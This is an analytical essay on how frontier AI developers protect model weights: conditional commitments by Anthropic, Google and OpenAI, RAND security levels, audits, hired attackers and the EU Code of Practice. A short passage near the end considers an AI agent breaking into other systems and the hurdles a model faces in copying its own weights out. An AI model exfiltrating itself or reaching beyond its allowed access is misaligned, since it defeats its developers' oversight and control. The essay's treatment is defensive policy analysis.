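However, in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors when the industry's risk is high, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Google has made no similar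 promise about its matching clause. Anthropic may redact its reports, though, so outsiders might see only part of the comparison.

### What Anthropic did in autumn 2026

The division between plans and recommendations soon had consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because a company can expect a doubling before any one model has caused it.

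Anthropic's own plans for the threshold therefore apply, but its policy still doesn't require it to reach SL4. The filing does not specify which future models the company means or when it expects them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Appendix A will soon apply too.

Before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though none of the three situations clearly required it to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay at the end of November, in a statement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur's *Anthropic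 pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's documents are the only evidence for either the original date or the new one, and that the company decides when its security is good enough to go on. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, as a business risk. The article accepts that a delay probably took place, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

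OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So a developer can act alone for some weeks despite competition. Building SL4 could take far longer, and neither company has shown that it would pause for that long.

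### OpenAI's clause and the rest of the industry

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much, compared with 2024, as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then requires security controls but does not tie them to a RAND level. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, OpenAI had not yet specified what a model at that level would require, and the framework calls for a halt to development until it has.

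On paper, a halt is a stronger promise than Google or Anthropic makes for automated research. But OpenAI can end the halt by specifying safeguards, and it isn't obliged to choose SL4. The cyber category, which has the same two levels, provides an example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designated the model Astra as Critical for cyber and described the stronger safeguards under which OpenAI would release it. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework at the time but was already preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

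OpenAI's policy also allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The press report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) connected this permission with growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

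These conditions make OpenAI's exception a narrower permission than Google's. OpenAI has to tell the public that it is using the exception, and matching a careless rival is not enough. The exception also applies only when a rival releases a model, so poor protection of a model that the rival uses only internally would not seem to count.

The other large American companies made less specific promises in the frameworks they published in 2025. xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state thief. Microsoft promised protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for high-risk models, and acknowledged that security for critical-risk models needed more work. Amazon set a threshold for fully automated AI research but described the security for it only in general terms. Meta set no threshold for AI research. For the dangers it did cover, Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely"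 enable the harm, so its judgment depended on what other models could already do.

### Adequate because everyone is equally weak

When a developer judges its security against that of other developers, the level it has to meet depends on which of them it compares itself with. Suppose four developers protect comparable models at SL4, SL3, SL3 and SL2. If each has to match only the weakest, the other three can drop to SL2. If each has to match the most common level, the SL4 developer can drop to SL3 and the SL2 developer has to rise to it. If each has to match the strongest, all four have to be at SL4.

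Once all four developers are at the same security level, the rule requires nothing more of them. This holds whether that level is SL4, SL2 or no protection at all, so the whole industry can satisfy the rule and still be unsafe.

It also misses a danger that affects all developers at once. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considered the number typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. If attackers could find such flaws just as easily, every developer's real protection would have fallen, perhaps by a whole security level. Each developer would still match the others, so all could go on calling their security adequate.

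OpenAI's condition prevents companies from excusing one another in a circle, at least if every company adopts it. A developer may then relax its safeguards only if it remains more protective than another developer. The weakest developer has nobody below it, so it must meet its full standard. Once it does, the next weakest has nobody below it either, and so on until all of them meet the standard. But if one company has no such rule and stays at SL1, the others can all lower their security to just above that level.

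Anthropic's Appendix A has a different weakness. Every developer could adopt it, keep all of its commitments, and still stay at SL3 indefinitely. This could happen if they were all at SL3 with equally capable models and none could argue that catastrophic risk was contained. No developer would be in the lead, have safety measures strong enough to oblige the others, or have a better safeguard to copy. Unlike Google's clause, Anthropic's rules would not allow developers to call SL3 adequate, and developers would have to acknowledge the danger in their risk reports, but the level of protection would be the same.

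In practice, security is unlikely to fall below SL2, which is probably worth its cost to a developer whatever its rivals do. Comparisons with rivals matter most for the expensive step from SL3 to SL4.

### The case for and against promising alone

Anthropic's main argument for conditional commitments is that if a careful developer slows down, less careful ones will take the lead. The argument is weaker if the second-place developer is just as careful, because society then loses little when the lead changes. Every leading company can also think of itself as the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will slow down.

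A developer whose weights are stolen also loses its lead. Suppose a company is nine weeks ahead and a six-week delay would make its model impossible to steal. If it delays, it keeps three weeks of its lead, whereas if it presses on, it keeps all nine unless the model is stolen, which would leave it with none. Judged by the expected lead alone, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of theft without it is more than two-thirds. A company that cares only about staying ahead will therefore often press on. The better reason to delay is the harm a thief might do with the model, but most of that harm would fall on others.

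The other argument for making commitments conditional is that it is more candid. Williams and Freund say Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and actually do so, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

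Williams and Freund also report the defence by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky acknowledges that moving away from an implied promise to pause is the biggest change. He stresses how much effort ASL-3 took, considers SL5 impossible for now, and thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. According to Williams and Freund's summary, Anthropic also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty about capabilities. A company that has to pause or buy very expensive safeguards when it declares a threshold met has a reason not to declare it.

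Later events fit that argument. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for evidence from its current models. It would have been less likely to do so if that had automatically required SL4. But it was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to disclose such things anyway.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, and they still hold some of their objections. They argue that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. A pause would have been a credible warning because it required a sacrifice, whereas a report that calls the risk too high and justifies going ahead will alarm people less. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting Anthropic's new reports. And if the problem is collective, Anthropic should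 push harder for regulation than it does. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals. Such a promise suits weight security well, because a company can keep it even if it cannot guarantee that it will stop a state from stealing its weights.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's priorities more generally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi goes through a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the company's abandoned promise to slow or stop, its huge purchases of computing power, and its heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to the first Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

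Unilateral promises have had some effect in the past. Anthropic says its early policy forced it to develop better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through recruitment. When new recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, and that its idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate".

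Companies can copy each other's exceptions as well as their good practices. Within about six months, three companies added or broadened language that allowed for rivals' failings. Anthropic broadened its footnote about rivals in October 2024, Google wrote in February 2025 that its own adoption might depend on others, and OpenAI added its clause in April. Nobody has shown that one change led to the next.

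### Conditions that could pull standards up

Recruits and customers can reward a safeguard only if they know about it. They can see whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not whether its maker isolates the model's weights. This lack of visibility also weakens Appendix A, because Anthropic's duties there begin only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. A rival that wanted to oblige Anthropic to match its SL4 protection would have to provide convincing evidence that it had reached SL4.

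A fixed floor would limit the damage from poor information. If every developer promised at least SL3 for a model that automates research, and promised to match anyone who did better, they could settle no lower than SL3. Anthropic has set such a floor by committing to keep its ASL-3 protections or better. But ASL-3 was designed to protect against thieves much weaker than the states that might want a model that automates research.

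Developers could also choose conditions that are easier to meet. Tech Trenches dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if all its competitors did, on the grounds that at least one would always refuse. Suppose that, of five developers, the first adopts SL4 regardless, the second if one other has, the third if two have, the fourth if three have and the fifth if all the others have. All five end up at SL4. If the first also waits for another developer, none of them has to adopt it, even though only one of the five promises has changed. Conditional promises therefore work only if at least one developer goes first and the conditions differ enough for each adoption to trigger the next. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only when all of them are careful, so it can only be the last step in such a sequence.

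The trigger has to be something that others can recognise. Anthropic revised the definition of its threshold of doubled progress in April and again in July 2026. In its August risk report, the company said the leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. According to Zinner, METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Even experts with the confidential data could not be sure, so a rival reading the public version had little chance of telling. Preparations for SL4 would need an earlier and simpler trigger, such as a date or a test score, because a developer that waits for the threshold itself will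 have the model before the security is ready.

Rivals also need to know that a promise will last. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that it was considering another update in November. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a competitor may get no warning. If a company started building SL4 because Anthropic has promised to match it, Anthropic could replace the policy before the work was finished. A year's notice of any weakening would make the promise much easier to rely on, and would barely restrict Anthropic if it intends to keep its word.

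## What "similar levels of protection" would mean and how it could be checked

Google's strongest claim about weight security is that such security protects society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Google has never defined "similar" or "relevant". Companies that promise to match each other's security need both definitions and a way to tell whether a rival has kept up.

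"Similar" could mean that two companies:

- use the same controls, such as hardware security keys and approval by two people for sensitive actions
- can stop the same class of attacker, by whatever means
- have the same chance of losing their weights to a thief in a given year

Controls are the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can go through a list. But a list that suits one company may not suit another. RAND warns that if a standard lets every organisation set its own requirements, some may follow it and still be insecure, while if it prescribes everything, security teams may work through the list and neglect the weaknesses of their own systems.

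The chance of theft is what matters to society, but companies with equally good defences can face very different risks because thieves target some more often than others. Suppose two developers each stop 95% of serious attempts, but the one with the better model faces twenty attempts a year and the other faces two. The first has a 64% chance of at least one successful theft that year, and the second about 10%. To cut its risk to 10%, the first would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts. Equal risk therefore requires much better defences at the company with the more attractive model. That is a sensible goal, but nobody can measure such small differences in a company's defences.

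The most practical way to compare developers' security is by the class of attacker it can stop. RAND defines its security levels this way, Google has adopted those levels as goals, and developers with different data centres can use different controls to reach them. But two companies can truthfully claim the same level and differ widely in how well they are protected.

### Two developers at SL3

Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, both say that their controls meet the goals of RAND's SL3. At both companies, each person who can reach the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing them, and each site that holds a copy has a 0.5% chance per year of losing it to outsiders. These risks are independent.

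| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| People who can reach the weights | 20 | 400 |
| Sites that hold a copy | 1 | 9 |
| Yearly chance of theft by an insider | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Yearly chance of theft by outsiders | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Yearly chance of any theft | 0.7% | 8.2% |

Thieves are almost twelve times as likely to steal Birch's weights as Alder's. Birch's claim to meet SL3 is still defensible, because RAND requires only that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and Birch has a 92% chance of avoiding a theft in a given year.

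RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Alder and Birch could each cite experts who support their choice.

Suppose a research team at Birch keeps a tenth copy on ordinary servers, where outsiders have a 10% chance per year of stealing it. Birch's total risk doubles to about 17%, although its nine protected sites are as secure as before. RAND warns about such less secure copies, and also that extra protection against one sort of attack, such as malicious code, doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, such as poor physical security.

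Companies may also mean different things by similar labels. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves sophisticated insiders out of the threats it covers, while RAND's SL3 should stop them. The definition of SL5 has also changed. RAND requires that one could plausibly claim to thwart "most" top-priority operations by the strongest states. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues drops "most" and describes security that could plausibly thwart such operations, not just security that one could plausibly claim would thwart them.

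An SL3 claim would be much easier to compare with others if the developer also stated which model it covers, how many copies exist, how many people can access them, which attackers it has planned for, and when someone last checked the protections. Most of these details would be of little use to someone trying to steal the model.

### Which organisations count

If the danger is that thieves will go elsewhere, the relevant organisations are those they could steal a comparable model from, including some that don't develop models themselves.

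A Chinese developer that keeps a comparable model private is as relevant as an American one. But good security there would protect the model mainly from criminals and foreign states. The Chinese government might order the company to hand the model over, and other governments may also have legal ways to obtain a model from a company in their territory. "Similar protection" against states can therefore only cover those that would have to steal the model.

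Developers that publish their weights are relevant because of which models they release rather than how they guard the files.

An agreement among companies that already have safety policies would leave out many of these developers. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. The twelve included firms from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese firms and not the French developer Mistral.

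A developer's level of protection depends partly on the security of any cloud host that runs its model. RAND considers five settings in which a model needs protection, including one where an outside organisation runs the model independently on its own premises. Even if the developer's own buildings are very secure, thieves can target the host instead. Thiergart and colleagues address part of this problem by having developers pass security requirements on to their suppliers and those suppliers' subcontractors.

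Evaluators are relevant if they hold the weights. Outside evaluators who only send questions to a model have no copy to steal, though they may have information about it that a thief would want. If a developer gives them a copy, their office counts as another site in the Alder and Birch table.

Earlier versions of a model need protection as well, because they can be about as useful to a thief as the final one. Google had outside groups test an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and found no material change in capability between that version and the final one.

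The simplest way to cover hosts, evaluators and old versions is to make each developer responsible for every copy of its weights, wherever it is held. "All relevant organisations" would then mean all developers of comparable models, and each would have to impose its standard on anyone it trusts with the weights.

### What developers and outside raters reveal

Most frontier developers have promised to protect their weights. METR found such commitments in eleven of the twelve policies; the exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. These are statements of intent, so a reader cannot tell from them which protections a company has put in place.

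Developers sometimes describe their actual security. xAI has said it could stop a motivated non-state thief, and Anthropic has reported building restricted clusters and fixing more than 18,000 security issues. Such statements are hard to interpret, because a company that fixes 18,000 issues may have had unusually weak systems or may have searched more thoroughly than its rivals. Outsiders also cannot tell how many serious issues the company has yet to find.

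Independent groups tested what Gemini 3 Pro could do, including whether it could help somebody make a weapon. Google calls this external safety testing. The tests are useful, but they don't measure how well Google guards the model's weights, which readers of reports on new models can easily miss.

The broadest independent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the latest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

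The index has six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Weight security is not one of them, so Anthropic's higher grade does not mean that its weights are harder to steal than Google's. A company could publish an excellent safety framework and protect its weights badly, or do the reverse.

The grades also depend on how much companies disclose. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that seven experts worked from public data and information that the companies provided, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing models. For weight security, this objection is reasonable because nobody needs to steal a published model, but it doesn't cover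 any models that Mistral keeps private or the risk that publication itself creates.

Outsiders cannot know, for any leading developer, how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can reach them, how often attackers hired to test security have broken in, or whether a foreign intelligence service already has access. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish some information about their security. It adds that one security team's private view of what is good enough can affect people far outside the company, which is a reason for somebody else to check it.

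### Stolen weights, misused accounts and intruding agents

Records of actual thefts would be the most direct evidence, but hardly any exist. RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks by 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

Even a perfect record would be weak evidence of good security. Suppose six developers have each gone three years without a theft and would certainly have noticed one. The chance of such a record would be 83% if each developer had a 1% chance of theft per year, and 40% if each had a 5% chance. The record therefore slightly supports the lower risk, but it doesn't show which of the six has the best security.

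People sometimes treat unrelated incidents as evidence about weight security. When a competitor opens false accounts and collects a model's answers, as US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing, the developer has failed to control how customers use its service, but the competitor doesn't obtain the weights.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers hasn't necessarily stolen its own weights. The agent usually runs on its developer's machines and sends commands over the internet. The victim's defences have failed, and so has the developer's control over what the agent can reach. This bears indirectly on weight security, because a model that can open unauthorised connections to the outside world has overcome one obstacle to copying itself out. It would still have to get access to its own weights and move terabytes of data without anyone stopping it.

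If developers reported all of these as "security incidents", ranking them by number of incidents would be misleading. A developer with many customers would report many misused accounts, while one that lost its weights once to a careful thief might report one incident or none.

### Why RAND's lists are not a standard

RAND says its lists of measures for each level are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing its judgment. It explains that systems differ, experts disagree, and the field keeps changing, so deciding whether a real system meets a level is difficult and sometimes controversial.

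RAND thinks the lists are useful for finding shortfalls. A company that lacks one SL3 measure may have a good substitute, but a company that lacks most of them probably isn't at SL3, even if it claims to be. An inspector could use the lists to ask a company about each missing measure, then judge whether its explanation is good enough. The result would depend on the inspector, but it would be much harder to fake than a general statement that controls "align" with SL3.

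Researchers have come closest to a full standard for the highest level, SL5. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) comes from a nonprofit task force founded a year earlier. It is written mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. It therefore starts with the work that takes longest, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip design.

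The draft describes a network with no outside connection, where every system that handles the weights directly is kept in a sealed-off area called a weight enclave. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Staff go through five tiers of vetting, and even those with the highest clearance may not be alone where protected information is handled.

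Under these measures, companies that spread the training of one model over several sites might have to stop, or carry updates between buildings by hand, perhaps once a day. Today's commercial AI chips also don't meet the draft's requirements. The memory protection of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, partly relies on a separate processor, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand an attacker who can tamper with the hardware.

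Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, and whether long-distance links between enclaves can withstand attacks by a state. They have left measures aimed specifically at misaligned models for later versions.

Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. They took part as individuals, and the acknowledgements state that contributing doesn't necessarily imply endorsement, so their employers shouldn't be counted as adopters.

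Adopting the draft would not give rivals independent proof either, because the company itself decides which models need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site manager approves the buildings. But an inspector could easily verify some of the measures without studying the company's software, for example by measuring how fast data leaves an enclave or confirming that no cable connects it to the internet.

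Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level (SL5). Nevo also worked on RAND's 2024 report, which concluded that companies would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place.

### Industry guidance and general security standards

Companies have to piece together guidance from several sources for SL3 and SL4, the levels in Google's recommendations for AI research. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Foundational Security Practices*, from July 2024, recommends encrypting weights, giving staff only the access they need, having two or more administrators approve critical operations, watching for insider threats, and hiring people to test the defences.

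Most of these practices correspond to RAND's SL2, while the insider programme and joint approvals correspond to SL3. But the Forum doesn't say which attackers a company following its advice should be able to stop. It based the recommendations on what its members had published and what their experts said, so they probably resemble the members' existing practice. It presents them as a starting point that may not apply to every firm, and joining the Forum doesn't commit a company to following them.

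The Frontier Model Forum called this brief the first in a series on securing frontier AI. According to its *Publications* page, its next brief with "security practices" in the title appeared almost two years later, in June 2026, and dealt with AI agents. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explicitly leaves out organisational security. The Forum's members have therefore published much more together about testing models and preventing misuse than about guarding weights.

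The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used material. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an addition to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, because high-security organisations already use that catalogue and can quickly see what is new. RAND includes another NIST standard, SP 800-171, among its SL3 measures. The Forum also recommends NIST's guidance on secure software development for generative AI.

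These documents cover much of the ordinary security work, but a company can follow NIST's guidance without reaching any particular RAND level. RAND notes that general frameworks such as NIST's have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. Alder and Birch could therefore both truthfully say that they use NIST's framework, even if their levels of protection differ.

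British and American agencies published joint guidelines for secure AI in November 2023. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* describes advice aimed mainly at developers, starting with raising staff awareness of threats and training programmers in secure coding. This advice is sensible for any AI company, whether or not a state wants its models. In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft of *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which was still awaiting approval.

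A common standard for weight security at SL3 could combine RAND's goal, NIST's controls and an agreed limit on how many copies of the weights exist and how many people have access to them. Writing this standard requires no new science, but getting companies to accept an inspector's verdict on whether they meet it is harder.

### Certificates and confidential audits

Many companies already pay outside auditors to examine their security under schemes such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such audits to demonstrate good practice and find gaps. Auditors can confirm that a company has the controls it describes, and customers get a certificate or a short report that doesn't reveal the details.

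A certificate of this kind is weak evidence of protection against state attackers, because the company has a large say in which systems the auditors examine and the schemes cover businesses of every sort. RAND's list for SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest set of requirements for ordinary cloud services that the US government buys, as only one item among dozens. This suggests that such certificates leave out much of what SL4 requires.

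Auditors could also examine weight security specifically. They would see the developer's defences in confidence and publish only a few facts: which model and which copies of it they examined, which class of attacker they considered, whether the company met the standard, and whether it refused them access to anything. METR reviewed Anthropic's unredacted risk report in a similar way, but that review concerned an argument about capabilities, whereas an auditor of weight security would have to inspect machines and interview staff.

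Such an audit changes a rival's behaviour only if the auditors are strict enough. In the earlier two-developer game, a developer whose security costs 4.4 will pay only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival has paid too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and auditors pass 95% of companies that meet the standard. If they also pass 20% of companies that don't, a rival's pass makes the developer about 83% sure, and it pays. If they pass 40% of companies that don't, it is only about 70% sure and doesn't pay. Lenient auditors can therefore leave an assurance problem unsolved even when every company has passed.

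Auditors who depend on the developer for their fees have a reason to be lenient. Developers could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce their security standards, to see what AI developers and the US government could learn from them.

Even an honest, competent auditor can miss things. RAND describes a break-in at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Auditors who looked only at the company's own servers would not have found the flaw. Auditors also see a system only as it is during their visit, and a researcher can make an unprotected copy of the weights the following week.

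Auditing across borders is harder still. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may eventually need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to withstand attacks by a state. Those agencies know best how states break in, so they would also make the most capable inspectors. But no American or Chinese developer would let the other country's agencies study its defences, because those are the attackers it most fears.

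### Hired attackers

Developers can also pay a team to try to steal the weights. RAND includes such tests from SL2 upwards. For SL3 it recommends an elite outside team with ample funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as a malicious insider. For SL4 it adds repeated attempts to get the weights out, some automated. The testers can target a dummy file of the same size in the same place instead of the real weights.

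A successful test shows that the defences have a hole, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. If a company's defences let through 5% of serious operations, ten independent tests would still all fail 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the defences stop at least 95% of operations, the company would need 59 failed attempts in a row.

RAND's upper limit on spending for one operation is $1 million for the attackers SL3 should stop and $10 million for those SL4 should stop. If each realistic test cost that much, 59 tests would cost $59 million at SL3 and $590 million at SL4. Testers who start with the design documents can work faster than real thieves, which makes the tests cheaper. But repeated tests by one team are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests.

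Hired testers also lack some of what a state has. RAND expects capable attackers to know of several software flaws that nobody has reported. In nine years, people reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, one of the main programs that encrypt internet traffic. Attackers had reportedly used an earlier OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, for months before it became public in 2014. A company can partly compensate by giving its testers a head start, for instance by letting them begin behind an outer layer of security as if it had already failed. This tests whether the remaining layers hold, but not how likely a thief is to get that far.

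A good programme of hired attacks could be quite convincing evidence that a developer meets SL3. At SL4, attacks that fail can rule out obvious weaknesses, but confidence has to come mostly from the design of the security system, such as physical isolation and limits on outgoing data.

### Sharing news of attacks

Developers could learn about each other's security by sharing information about incidents. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws, dangerous capabilities and threats, including attempts to get unauthorised access to models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found it unclear how members were using the agreement.

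The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, says that members have shared all three kinds of information and improved their security as a result. It gives no figures or examples of attacks on weights. The Forum plans to invite other frontier companies to take part, which would matter because Google's call refers to "all relevant organisations", and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

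The agreement isn't designed for checking up on rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting threats, improving safeguards and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems, but verifying another member's promises is not one of them. The uses are restricted because a company will say less about a break-in if its competitors can use the information against it.

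The Forum distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event. It warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. It also wants precise definitions, since companies that interpret vague definitions differently will produce reports that nobody can compare. For weight security, a precise trigger for reporting might be any unauthorised access to a system that stores the weights, with a separate category for confirmed copying.

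Even with good definitions, the number of reports is a poor measure of security. Suppose one developer suffers ten intrusions and detects 90% of them, while another suffers twenty and detects 20%. The first reports nine and the second four, so the worse-protected company looks better. Details of how attackers got in are more informative. If one developer reports that attackers came in through a program its rivals also use, the others can look for the same flaw before anyone exploits it against them.

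## Security standards set by governments

A government can set a minimum level of security for model weights, require developers to disclose how they protect them, or pay for some of the protection. Its rules can bind companies that would never join an industry agreement. Companies that do join one may also settle for a level of security that serves their interests better than the public's.

By late 2026, the European Union had come closest to setting a minimum security standard. Three US states had passed disclosure laws, while the federal government relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. None of the measures in the table sets a particular RAND level.

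| Measure | Does it set a minimum for weight security? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Partly: developers must meet listed objectives, but they choose which attackers to defend against | Developers of the most advanced models on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | No: developers publish their own practices | Large frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, though a regulator can make further rules | Large frontier developers |
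| Illinois' SB 315 | No: developers publish their own practices and hire outside auditors | Large frontier developers |
| US export rule of January 2025 | No: it required licences for sending weights abroad, and officials stopped enforcing it in May 2025 | Exporters of advanced closed models |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Six companies, without legal force |

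### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*.

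Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and "other expected threat actors", taking into account the model's current and expected capabilities. States are obvious candidates to steal a model that can automate AI research, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out. But each developer sets its own goal, so two signatories with equally capable models could choose different ones.

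The Code also lists security objectives, with measures for achieving each of them. Among other things, signatories have to:

- keep a registry of every device and location that stores a copy of the weights
- encrypt stored weights, and decrypt them only for legitimate use
- limit how many people have direct access, and harden the software that can reach the weights, for instance by limiting its rate of output
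- check the backgrounds of staff who could read or change the weights
- run models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out
- have people try to break in, and test the integrity of their own staff

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it can justify the change. Most of the measures resemble those on RAND's lists for SL2 and SL3. Confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, is listed only "as appropriate". The registry would reveal a stray copy like the one on Birch's ordinary servers. Europe's minimum is therefore a set of objectives that everybody must meet, but it doesn't specify how strong an attacker the defences must withstand.

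Signatories describe their security goal and all their security measures in a report to the Commission's AI Office, including how far the measures follow guidance such as RAND's. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office can therefore compare developers' security, but rivals and the public cannot. If someone steals the weights or a model copies itself outside the developer's systems, the developer must file a first report within five days of learning of it.

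The AI Office normally receives the security report only when a model goes on the market. Before then, a company could spend months internally using a model that automates AI research, which is when a thief would want it most. The Code's security duties also apply during development, but the AI Office would have little information to help it enforce them. Signatories need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and a large company will rarely conclude that it is.

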